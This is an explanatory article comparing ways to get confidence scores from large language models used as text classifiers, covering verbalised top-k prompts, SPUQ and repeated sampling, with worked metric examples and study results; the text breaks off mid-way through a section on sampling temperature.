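# Sampling-based uncertainty methods such as SPUQ compared with verbalised top-k confidence for classification by large language models

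## What a confidence score for a classifier must do

Text classification means assigning a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as labelling a film review "positive" or "negative" or sending a customer's message to the right department. A large language model, a program trained to continue text, can do this without being trained for the particular task. The user writes an instruction that lists the labels, adds the text, and reads the label from the reply. But the reply contains only the label, so it looks the same whether the model classifies that kind of text correctly almost every time or only half the time.

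A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 meant to reflect how likely a prediction is to be correct. If a model returns only text, we can get a score in two main ways. Sampling-based methods run the model several times and measure how much the answers agree. One of them, SPUQ (sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification), also alters the prompt between runs. Verbalised top-k prompts the model once for its k most likely labels and a probability for each.

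### A film review and a threshold

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, print the prompts they used on SST-2, a standard test set of 872 sentences from film reviews. The plain prompt asks the model to return only "negative" or "positive". Another asks for the label followed by a percentage, and a longer one asks for the two best guesses with a probability for each. One sentence in the set, "too much of the humor falls flat", is easy to classify. The confidence score starts to matter in harder cases, such as a review that praises the acting but criticises the plot.

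The classifier's operator compares the confidence score with a threshold, accepts labels that score at or above it without review, and sends the rest to a person or to a stronger, more expensive model. Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that the system can also decline to answer or trigger an outside check.

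How much work this saves depends on the score. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a component trained to score an agent's answers let through 62% of them at 95% accuracy, using a threshold of 0.53. The errors among those answers made up about 3% of the whole workload. At a target of 97% accuracy, the share let through fell to 38%. The model's self-reported score could not be used to automate any of the work, because no threshold on it reached even 90% accuracy.

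### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a classifier labels ten reviews and someone checks the labels by hand.

| Confidence score | Predictions | Correct | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| All | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |

The scores are too high at every level, averaging 0.85 against an accuracy of 0.70. They do point the right way, since accuracy falls as the score falls. Wang and Zhang state these as two separate demands. Ranking, or discrimination, requires that of any two predictions the one with the higher score is also the more likely to be correct. Calibration requires the number itself to match observed accuracy:

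$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = q) = q$$

Of the predictions scored 0.8, then, about 80% should be correct.

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a random correct prediction has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. Seven correct and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs. Each of the four correct predictions at 0.95 is above the wrong ones at 0.85 and 0.60 and tied with the wrong one at 0.95, which gives 2.5 points. Together, these four add 10 points. The two correct predictions at 0.85 add 1.5 each, and the one at 0.60 adds 0.5. The total is 13.5 out of 21, or 0.643. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would get 1.

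**ECE** (expected calibration error) measures calibration. One sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. For the ten reviews this is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.183 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.15. The usual reference for the measure is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It found that calibration in neural networks could get worse even while classification error fell, so a more accurate model does not necessarily have more trustworthy scores.

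ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare because the formula varies. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which introduced verbalised top-k, defines ECE as an "average (squared) error". Squaring the gaps gives 0.023 for the ten reviews. *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a mean over the bins and mentions no weights. An unweighted mean would give 0.144.

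A useless score can also have a perfect ECE. Tian and colleagues give the example of a system that guesses at random between two labels and always reports 50%. Similarly, if all ten reviews get a score of 0.70, ECE drops to 0, AUROC drops to 0.5, and no threshold can separate correct labels from incorrect ones. Replacing 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60 with the observed accuracies 0.80, 0.67 and 0.50 also brings ECE to 0, but AUROC stays at 0.643 because the order has not changed. A user with labelled data can therefore often repair poor calibration by rescaling the scores, but no rescaling that keeps the order will improve a poor ranking.

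The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the score $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and confident errors raise it most. The wrong label at 0.95 adds 0.9025 to the sum, while each correct label at 0.95 adds only 0.0025. The ten terms sum to 2.2, so the Brier score is 0.22. A single figure is hard to interpret because it depends on both calibration and ranking. Replacing each of the three confidence values with its observed accuracy lowers the score to 0.197. Giving every review a confidence of 0.70 also lowers it, to 0.21, even though identical values cannot rank the reviews.

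### Rejecting the least confident labels

The **accuracy-rejection curve** comes closest to how people use a threshold. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009) introduced it in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, with healthcare in mind, where it can be safer to leave a case unclassified. Predictions are rejected from the lowest score upwards, and the curve plots the accuracy of those that remain against the fraction rejected. Before any rejections, accuracy on the ten reviews is 0.70. Rejecting the two scored 0.60 leaves six correct out of eight, or 0.75, and rejecting the three scored 0.85 as well leaves four out of five, or 0.80. The area under this curve, the AUARC, depends on the accuracy of the labels as well as on their ranking, so a method that picks better labels can have a higher AUARC without having better scores.

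The ten reviews have only three distinct scores, so rejecting exactly one of them, or exactly four, means breaking a tie arbitrarily. Tied scores can also distort the area, depending on how the points are joined. Real classifiers have the same problem. When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-32B for a label and a percentage on SST-2, it returned only eight different percentages across the whole test set. Rejecting 23.6% of the predictions gave 97.9% accuracy. The next available threshold rejected 39.7%, so a user who insisted on 98% had to send another sixth of the reviews to a person. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) therefore treats the number of usable thresholds as a separate criterion from calibration and ranking.

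Calibration matters most when the threshold comes from a cost calculation. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, compares the cost of an undetected error with that of a human review. Suppose an error costs ten times as much as a review and the reviewers make no mistakes. Accepting a label is then cheaper than reviewing it only if its chance of being wrong is below one in ten, so the threshold should be 0.90. Five of the ten labels pass this threshold, and one of those five is wrong. The error costs 10 units and reviewing the other five labels costs 5, for a total of 15. Reviewing all ten would have cost 10, so the overconfident scores made automation more expensive than manual review.

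*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested whether items that a model called Jev scored at 0.9 or more would be at least 85% accurate on the median task, while making up at least 15% of the items. They made up 37.6% of the items, but their accuracy was only 81.5%. The worst result was on a task that involved labelling empathy, where 78% of the items scored at least 0.9 and only 38.3% of those were correct, compared with 37.1% for the task as a whole. The scores on this task were poorly calibrated, and they also ranked items poorly, since accuracy on the confident items was barely higher than overall accuracy. On most other tasks, the ranking was still of some use.

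### When a service withholds probabilities

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and it computes a probability for each possible next token. The probability of the token "negative" could serve as the confidence score for that label, without repeated runs or a special prompt. Services that expose this probability usually give its logarithm, the token log-probability.

Many services do not expose log-probabilities, or do so only under some settings. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove log-probabilities from a request unless reasoning (the text a model generates before its answer) is switched off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow reasoning to be switched off, so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do allow it. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's OpenAI-compatible interface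 ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the field empty. Support in Google's models is less clear. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, the developer J_Kvt reported getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did return them.

White-box methods use token probabilities or the model's internal states. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* that closed models increasingly rule these methods out. Black-box methods remain available because they use only the text a model returns, and both verbalised top-k and sampling work this way. However, sampling relies on some randomness in the output, and providers have begun to restrict the temperature, the setting that controls it.

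Users who can't see token log-probabilities may not lose much. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested these as a confidence score on four text classification datasets, using Qwen3-32B, whose weights are public. The average AUROC was 0.623 with reasoning off and 0.529, barely above chance, with reasoning on. Reasoning may lower the AUROC because it usually determines the label before the model writes its answer, so the label's token gets a high probability whether the label is right or wrong.

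### Ambiguous texts and missing knowledge

A label can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the input, when the text admits several answers and further training would not settle which is right. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) gives ambiguous inputs and conflicting annotations as sources of this uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it.

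*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) gives a good example of aleatoric uncertainty. The task was to infer a person's numerical rating of an experience from their written comment. One person gave a positive verdict but also a grievance, and said they would "only attend if invited or win tickets". The model predicted a 5 and reported medium confidence, but the actual rating was 10. A human reader could easily have made the same mistake, because the comment does not determine the rating.

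*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) cites niche technical knowledge and events after a model's training as sources of epistemic uncertainty. For example, a review might call a new film "every bit as good as" a notorious flop released after the training data ended. Someone who remembers the flop would read this as an insult, but a model that has never encountered it will probably return "positive", perhaps with high confidence.

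The difference affects where to send a text whose label is doubtful. A newer model may well have information about the flop, so passing the review on makes sense, but passing on the ambiguous comment would mostly produce a second guess. A single confidence score cannot show which situation applies, and it is doubtful how far anyone can separate the two. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* says that fully separating them is difficult, and *The Origins of Stochasticity* calls the division too crude for language models.

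Gao and colleagues built SPUQ on the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They attribute aleatoric uncertainty mainly to the variety of valid ways to answer, much of which disappears when the model must choose between two labels. Their concern about ordinary resampling applies more directly to classification. If a model is confidently wrong, running the same prompt again tends to repeat the error, and the agreement between runs then looks like evidence that the answer is right. SPUQ alters the prompt to try to expose such cases. AUROC and ECE compare confidence only with whether labels are correct, so a good result on either doesn't prove that a method has captured epistemic uncertainty in particular.

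### The two procedures in outline

Verbalised top-k needs a single request. The prompt asks for the k most likely labels and the probability that each is correct. The user keeps the label with the highest probability and uses that probability as the confidence score. For the film review, k would be 2, and a reply might give "negative" 90% and "positive" 10%. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where considering alternative answers reduces people's overconfidence.

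SPUQ varies the original prompt in several ways that should preserve its meaning, for instance by paraphrasing it or changing the temperature, and the model answers each version. In the simplest version for a classifier, the confidence score is the fraction of altered prompts that return the same label as the original. If the original prompt returns "negative" and four of five paraphrases do too, the score is 0.8. SPUQ extends a simpler method that samples the unaltered prompt repeatedly and uses the most common label's share of the answers as the score. Wang and Zhang tested both SPUQ and verbalised top-k on open-ended question answering. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested verbalised top-2 and repeated sampling on text classification, but did not include SPUQ.

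## Asking the model for its k most likely labels

The user has to make several choices to turn a top-k reply into a confidence score. Some of them, such as whether to rescale the probabilities, can change which labels pass a threshold.

### From prompt to score

Tian and colleagues wrote the original prompt for open questions. It begins "Provide your {k} best guesses and the probability that each is correct", instructs the model to add nothing else, and gives numbered slots for the reply. G1 is the most likely guess and P1 is the probability that it is correct, and so on down to Gk and Pk. For classification, the prompt also needs the list of allowed labels and an instruction to copy them exactly.

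The right value of k depends on how many labels there are. Setting k = 2 covers every label in a two-label task, but if the task is to route messages to ten departments, it leaves eight without a probability, and the correct one may be among them. Setting k to the full number of labels avoids this, but the reply gets longer and the model has to assign probabilities to labels it would never have chosen.

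Recent work often uses k = 2. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) and *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) both do so for their top-k baselines. The latter also tested larger values with the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. Calibration improved slightly when k equalled the number of options, with an ECE of 0.216, compared with 0.230 for k = 2 and 0.233 for k = 4. AUROC was best with k = 2, at 0.772, compared with 0.743 for k = 4 and 0.749 with every option listed. Accuracy fell from 0.716 with k = 2 to 0.695 with every option listed, while a plain prompt without confidence scores reached 0.720.

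Next, a program has to extract the labels and numbers from the reply, which often fails. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, lost 17% of replies on average across 80 models. Some replies implied an answer without stating it, and some reasoning models ran out of tokens before answering. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, produced up to 5,000 unusable replies to about 12,000 questions. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, left out the Falcon and Mistral families because of trouble getting replies in the right format.

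A classifier's parser should reject any reply that includes a label not on the list, repeats a label or gives a guess without a number. It should also convert "85%" to 0.85. The evaluation must still count rejected replies, because someone has to label those texts. Leaving them out understates the labelling work and may overstate the method's accuracy.

The user keeps the label with the highest probability, regardless of its position in the list, though it is usually the first guess. If two labels have a probability of 0.50 each, choosing the one listed first is a reasonable way to break the tie.

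### Whether to rescale

Suppose the reply for a film review is "positive 0.80, negative 0.35". These add up to 1.15, which is impossible for two labels of which exactly one is correct. The model has not disobeyed the prompt, though, which requests a probability for each guess and never says that they must sum to 1. Dividing by the total repairs this:

$$c = \frac{p_{\max}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j} = \frac{0.80}{0.80 + 0.35} \approx 0.70$$

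This kind of rescaling can change the order of the predictions. If a second review gets "positive 0.75, negative 0.20", its raw score is below the first review's 0.80, but its rescaled score of 0.79 is above the first review's 0.70. AUROC depends only on this order, so the rescaling can raise or lower it.

Rescaling the k confidences to sum to 1 makes sense when the guesses cover every label, but it can inflate the scores when they don't. For example, if a model choosing among ten departments labels a message "billing 0.50, refunds 0.20", dividing by 0.70 raises billing to 0.71 and leaves no probability for the other eight. One solution is to divide only when the sum exceeds 1.

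On three multiple-choice datasets, Wang and colleagues had models score every option without requiring the scores to sum to 1, then rescaled them by dividing each score by the total. For GPT-4.1, this cut ECE from 0.223 to 0.109 and raised AUROC from 0.680 to 0.750. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ECE fell from 0.391 to 0.145, but AUROC rose only from 0.629 to 0.645. On open-ended questions, rescaling lowered AUROC for both models, from 0.733 to 0.674 for GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues add that rescaling helped only on the harder datasets. Classification with a fixed list of labels resembles the multiple-choice case, so rescaling is worth trying there, but the raw score should be kept for comparison.

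### The experiments that introduced top-k

Training chat models on human feedback rewards the answers people prefer, which can push nearly all the token probability onto one answer. Tian and colleagues confirmed on Llama-2-70B that this training generally worsened the calibration of the log-probabilities. They wanted to know whether the confidence scores a model writes out would be better calibrated.

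They tested five models on 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (school science), and on all 817 from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The models answered in free text, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 checked whether each answer matched the reference. The table gives the ECE of the single-request prompt with k = 1, 2 and 4, in that order.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
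| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.068 / 0.050 / 0.054 | 0.234 / 0.132 / 0.065 | 0.389 / 0.361 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.024 / 0.025 / 0.041 | 0.201 / 0.140 / 0.056 | 0.350 / 0.315 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.049 / 0.046 / 0.075 | 0.265 / 0.207 / 0.151 | 0.440 / 0.450 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.072 / 0.049 / 0.072 | 0.204 / 0.134 / 0.048 | 0.345 / 0.359 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.071 / 0.060 / 0.069 | 0.196 / 0.153 / 0.105 | 0.386 / 0.340 / 0.231 |

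On SciQ, every increase in k lowered the error for every model. On TruthfulQA, k = 4 gave the lowest error for every model, although the errors were still large. On TriviaQA, where the models were already fairly well calibrated, k = 4 never gave the lowest error, and for GPT-4 and Claude 1 it gave a higher error than a single guess.

The comparison also included a sampling baseline, which drew ten answers and used the most common answer's share as the score. With GPT-4, the baseline's ECE was 0.078 on TriviaQA, 0.219 on SciQ and 0.445 on TruthfulQA, so top-4 was better calibrated on all three. With GPT-3.5, drawing 20 samples instead of ten made no meaningful difference.

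The results for ranking are mixed. Tian and colleagues do not report AUROC. Their "AUC" column gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of questions answered, which is close to the AUARC and, like it, depends on how many answers are correct. On this measure, top-4 and sampling were nearly level for GPT-4 on TriviaQA (0.959 and 0.950) and SciQ (0.815 and 0.820), but top-4 was well ahead on TruthfulQA (0.619 and 0.462). For Claude 1, sampling scored higher on all three datasets, with 0.915 against 0.814 on TriviaQA. Raising k did not reliably increase this area. For Claude 2 on SciQ, going from one guess to four cut ECE from 0.204 to 0.048 but lowered the area from 0.776 to 0.711.

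A user with some labelled data can instead use temperature scaling to get much of the same calibration gain. This method raises the probabilities to a power $\beta$, the only number that has to be fitted on the labelled examples. Tian and colleagues fitted it on a fifth of the questions. For GPT-4 on SciQ, it reduced the calibration error of the single-guess prompt from 0.201 to 0.084 and left that of the top-4 prompt almost unchanged, at 0.059. The gap between the two prompts shrank from 0.145 to 0.025.

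The researchers also tried a two-stage version with GPT-3.5, in which the model gives its guesses first and their probabilities in a second round. With k = 4, this doubled the error on SciQ from 0.065 to 0.130 and raised it on TruthfulQA from 0.203 to 0.270. On TriviaQA the error fell slightly, from 0.054 to 0.050. Having the model explain its reasoning first did not noticeably improve calibration in any variant, so neither result gives much reason to pay for a second request.

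### Why listing alternatives might help

Tian and colleagues borrowed a technique from psychology called "considering the opposite", in which people think about how their first judgement could be wrong. By analogy, a model that has to write down an alternative answer would take it into account when setting the probability of the answer it ranks first.

Another explanation that fits much of the data is that listing several answers may simply lead the model to state lower confidence in all of them. These models were overconfident, so lower confidence reduces ECE even if it carries no new information about which answers are wrong. This would explain why the gain was large on TruthfulQA and SciQ and mostly absent on TriviaQA, and why the ranking often did not improve when calibration did.

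Wang and colleagues provide evidence that, in at least some models, asking for two guesses does more than lower every confidence score by the same rule, which would not have raised AUROC. On their multiple-choice datasets, GPT-4.1's AUROC rose from 0.648 with a single guess to 0.734 with top-2, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 0.689 to 0.707. For two smaller Qwen3 models, however, ECE fell slightly and AUROC did not improve.

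Yang and colleagues found a similar split by model size. They tested 17 prompts, including Tian's top-4, on 11 models and ten question-answering datasets. Asking for several ranked guesses produced significantly less reliable confidence scores than simpler prompts did for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It produced more reliable scores for models with at least 32 billion parameters and for OpenAI's GPT models.

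It is unclear how any of this carries over to a classifier with two labels. On a trivia question, the model has to generate the rival answer, which may reveal a good reason to doubt its first one. When the prompt already lists "negative" and "positive", the model is given the rival answer. If its two probabilities were coherent, the second would be 1 minus the first and would add no information.

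### Scoring every label

Wang and colleagues extend the idea of alternatives with the verbalised probability distribution. The model reasons step by step, lists all the possible answers and gives each a probability, and the prompt requires the probabilities to sum to 1. For open questions, a "None of the above" entry holds the remaining probability. As in top-k, the user keeps the highest-rated answer and its probability.

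The table compares the three prompts on multiple-choice questions, averaged over MMLU-Pro and two medical exams, MedQA and MedXpertQA. Each cell gives ECE and then AUROC.

| Model | Single guess | Top-2 | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.425 / 0.658 | 0.393 / 0.655 | 0.202 / 0.670 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.313 / 0.656 | 0.302 / 0.645 | 0.171 / 0.680 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 / 0.648 | 0.178 / 0.734 | 0.136 / 0.760 |
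| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.241 / 0.689 | 0.195 / 0.707 | 0.143 / 0.733 |

The distribution scored best on both measures in every row, and accuracy hardly differed between the prompts. Most of the benefit was in calibration. Much of that came from requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, since ECE for Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 0.202 to 0.391 when the researchers removed this requirement.

One printed example shows how a model arrives at such scores. The question concerned advertising rules and had nine options. All three prompts led to option I. The single-guess prompt gave it a confidence of 0.98, and the top-2 prompt gave it 0.95, along with 0.35 for option H. With the distribution prompt, the model first gave option I 0.60. Its scores added up to 1.15, so it cut the five least likely options from 0.05 to 0.02 each to bring the total to 1, and left the 0.60 unchanged. The model had evidently started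 lower because it had to leave room for the other options.

Giving probability to other options hurts calibration when the model's first choice is nearly always correct. With Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model, ECE on MedQA was 0.029 for top-2 and 0.148 for the distribution, at accuracies of 0.79 and 0.81. On MedXpertQA, where the model answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly, the distribution did better, with an ECE of 0.345 against 0.607 for top-2. Both results are consistent with the view that these prompts work largely by lowering the scores. For an easy task such as classifying sentiment in film reviews, it is therefore worth checking whether the distribution makes the scores too low.

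The catch-all entry could be useful for classifiers with dozens of labels, where the model might score the three most likely and put the remaining probability on "any other label". Wang and colleagues tested it only on open questions, where removing it raised ECE from 0.331 to 0.501 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but only from 0.100 to 0.126 for GPT-4.1.

Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs*, studied actual classification. In their all-label prompt, they gave the model a conversation between a user and an assistant, with a guide for scoring a quality such as coherence, and asked for the probability that each possible score is correct. The probabilities need not sum to 1, and the score with the highest probability becomes the prediction. They tried this with Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

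On HelpSteer2, a public set of 1,038 conversations with ratings from 0 to 4, scoring all labels gave better average ECE and AUROC than a single stated confidence. On a proprietary set of 314 longer conversations, however, scoring all labels did worse than two other methods. It had an ECE of 0.169 and an AUROC of 0.591, compared with 0.086 and 0.672 for self-consistency, which scores a label by how often repeated answers agree with it, and 0.101 and 0.623 for log-probabilities.

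This is one of the few direct comparisons of an all-label prompt with sampling on a classification task, but it has weaknesses. The paper reports a temperature of 0.1 throughout, at which repeated answers barely vary. It also says that every experiment used a single call to the model, although self-consistency requires several. It lists top-k with k = 2 and k = 4 among its baselines but gives no results for either, so it is unclear whether scoring all the labels improved on scoring a few.

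Bodhwani and colleagues improved their method by having the model reconsider its assessment of each label, and then by adjusting the result for ordered labels such as star ratings. If $C_i$ is the probability stated for label $i$ and $E$ is the predicted label, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i \, W(i,E)}{\sum_i C_i}, \qquad W(i,E) = \frac{1}{1+|i-E|}$$

The formula also includes a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to four stars, 0.3 to five and 0.1 to one. The adjusted score for four stars is 0.6 + 0.3/2 + 0.1/4 = 0.775. If the model had given all of the remaining 0.4 to one star, the score would be 0.70.

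Reconsideration alone raised AUROC on the proprietary set to 0.697 but worsened ECE to 0.301. Adding the adjustment brought AUROC to 0.740 and ECE to 0.175. When the stated probabilities already sum to 1, the formula can only raise the score, because it adds partial credit for neighbouring labels. The adjusted score is therefore closer to a measure of whether the answer is right or nearly right, and it has no meaning for unordered labels such as departments.

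### Overconfidence and round numbers

Stated confidence tends to be too high and varies little with the difficulty of the task. In tests by Yang and colleagues, average accuracy ranged from about 0.5 on the hardest dataset to 0.9 on the easiest, while average confidence stayed high on all of them. Larger models were better calibrated, but mostly because their accuracy was higher and so closer to their confidence.

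Stated confidence values also cluster. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that in earlier work by Xiong and colleagues, most were between 80% and 100%, and most were multiples of five. Top-k reduced the calibration error in those experiments too.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) measured how confidence scores clustered when six newer models gave a single answer and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA. Each model's three most common scores made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for 42.1% of the questions and was right on 85% of those.

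Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. This is worse than ordinary overconfidence for someone who wants to accept only reliable answers, because even the strictest threshold would accept about two-thirds of the answers, and about a fifth of those would be wrong. The scores were still somewhat useful for ranking, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88 across the six models.

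Dai and Wang tried several ranges and found that a coarser scale helped slightly, though 0–5 was too coarse. They measured the share of the available information about correctness that each score captured, where 1 means all of it. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 raised this share from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. The 0–20 scale has 21 values, as many as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100, so it may lose little of the detail that the models were using. When the scale started at 60 instead of 0, the scores still stayed near the top.

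Rescaled top-k scores can take more values than these, since 0.95 becomes 0.90 next to an alternative at 0.10 and 0.83 next to one at 0.20. This gives the user more thresholds to choose from, but the extra values arise only because the model's stated probabilities don't sum to 1. We would need to test whether they help separate right labels from wrong ones.

### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes to the prompt can affect calibration as much as the choice between asking for one guess and asking for several. Tian's group had found stated confidence well calibrated, while Xiong's had found it poorly calibrated. To find out why, Yang and colleagues ran both groups' single-answer prompts on the same models and datasets. Tian's wording gave better calibrated scores, especially with large models, so the prompts explain at least part of the disagreement.

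The most effective change for small models was asking for "the probability that your answer is correct" instead of a "confidence score". Large models did best with a prompt that combined this phrase with a longer explanation of what the number should reflect and five worked examples, reaching an average ECE of about 0.07. But the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, often copied its confidence from one of the examples, so the researchers had to discard those replies.

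*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the scores each model gave when the confidence request was worded differently, including changes of scale from 0–1 to 0–10. Larger models' scores agreed better across wordings. A threshold chosen with one prompt may not suit another, so the user should choose it again after any edit to the prompt.

### Differences between models

The study by Tao and colleagues gives the widest view of how stated confidence varies between models. In it, 80 models from 2025 or earlier answered MMLU-Pro questions with a short explanation, one answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. This is the single-guess prompt, not top-k. Accuracy in the table covers only the replies that the researchers' program could read.

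| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, reasoning on | 0.880 | 0.025 | 0.778 |
| Grok 3 beta | 0.774 | 0.081 | 0.790 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.782 | 0.119 | 0.755 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.176 | 0.748 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.785 | 0.177 | 0.721 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.915 | 0.075 | 0.578 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.421 | 0.498 | 0.525 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 0.263 | 0.677 | 0.495 |

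Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were almost equally accurate, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each had more than twice the ECE of Grok 3. Phi-4-reasoning had the highest accuracy in the table and a low ECE, but its scores hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The two weakest models' scores were close to useless for ranking. A user who switches models therefore cannot assume that the new model's scores will be as well calibrated or as useful for ranking, even if it labels texts equally well.

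Reasoning before the answer generally helped. With Qwen3-32B, it cut ECE from 0.228 to 0.099 and raised AUROC from 0.689 to 0.733. Accuracy also rose, from 0.697 to 0.841. This accounts for some of the improvement in calibration, because an overconfident model becomes better calibrated when it gets more answers right.

Findings differ on how stated confidence compares with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, for models without special calibration training, stated confidence separates errors from correct answers less well than token probabilities do. Tao and colleagues found that stated confidence did as well as token probabilities for Qwen3-32B without reasoning and better for GPT-4.1 (0.748 against 0.684). However, they averaged token probabilities over the whole reply, including the explanation,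 which may have obscured the signal from the answer itself.

They also compared the stated number with a majority vote over ten sampled answers, using Qwen3 models without reasoning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the vote had an ECE of 0.101 against 0.228 for the stated number, and an AUROC of 0.783 against 0.689. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC gap was much smaller (0.716 against 0.691). The vote used ten times as many replies, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference a top-k prompt would have made up.

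## Running the same prompt several times

A language model samples each token from the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can return "negative" on one run and "positive" on the next. Repeated sampling uses this variation to calculate a confidence score.

### From draws to a vote share

The user sets the temperature above zero, sends the same prompt $n$ times as separate requests and counts how often each label comes back. The most common label becomes the prediction, and its vote share is the confidence score:

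$$c = \frac{\max_y n_y}{n}$$

Here $n_y$ is the number of runs that returned label $y$. Replies without a valid label should still count towards $n$. Otherwise three votes for "negative" and two unusable replies would give a score of 1.00 instead of 0.60.

The method began as a way to get more accurate answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models work through each problem 40 times and kept the most common answer. With Google's PaLM-540B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also noticed that accuracy was higher on questions where more of the runs agreed, and suggested using agreement to estimate uncertainty.

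Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, tested this on open questions, with ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, vote share had an ECE of 0.143, compared with 0.189 for token probabilities. On TriviaQA, vote share did worse than token probabilities, at 0.119 against 0.038. It was also worse at identifying the safest answers. On Natural Questions, the most confident tenth of answers were 77.0% accurate when ranked by vote share and 83.1% when ranked by token probability. Ten answers per question may be too few for this ranking, because all the questions with unanimous answers tie at 1.00.

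### Majority label or fixed label

Some studies choose the label first and then measure how many runs agree with it. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026), a model marks students' answers, and its confidence score is the share of samples that match its final mark. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) counts the chosen answer along with the samples that match it.

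Suppose a run at temperature zero labels a review "positive", and five more runs at a higher temperature return "negative" three times and "positive" twice. The majority method predicts "negative" with a score of 0.60. The fixed-label method keeps "positive" and gives it a score of 0.40, or 0.50 if it also counts the original answer.

With two labels, the majority share cannot fall below 0.50, while the fixed-label share can fall to 0 if every new run gives the other label. The fixed-label method suits a classifier that is already in use, because it adds a score without changing any labels. The majority method changes some labels, which can correct errors.

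### What the temperature does

At temperature zero the runs agree trivially, as *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) points out, and lower temperatures generally increase agreement. For a classifier that returns one of two single-token labels without reasoning first, we can calculate the effect. If the model gives a label probability $p$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $\tau$ the probability becomes

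$$p_\tau = \frac{p^{1/\tau}}{p^{1/\tau} + (1-p)^{1/\tau}}$$

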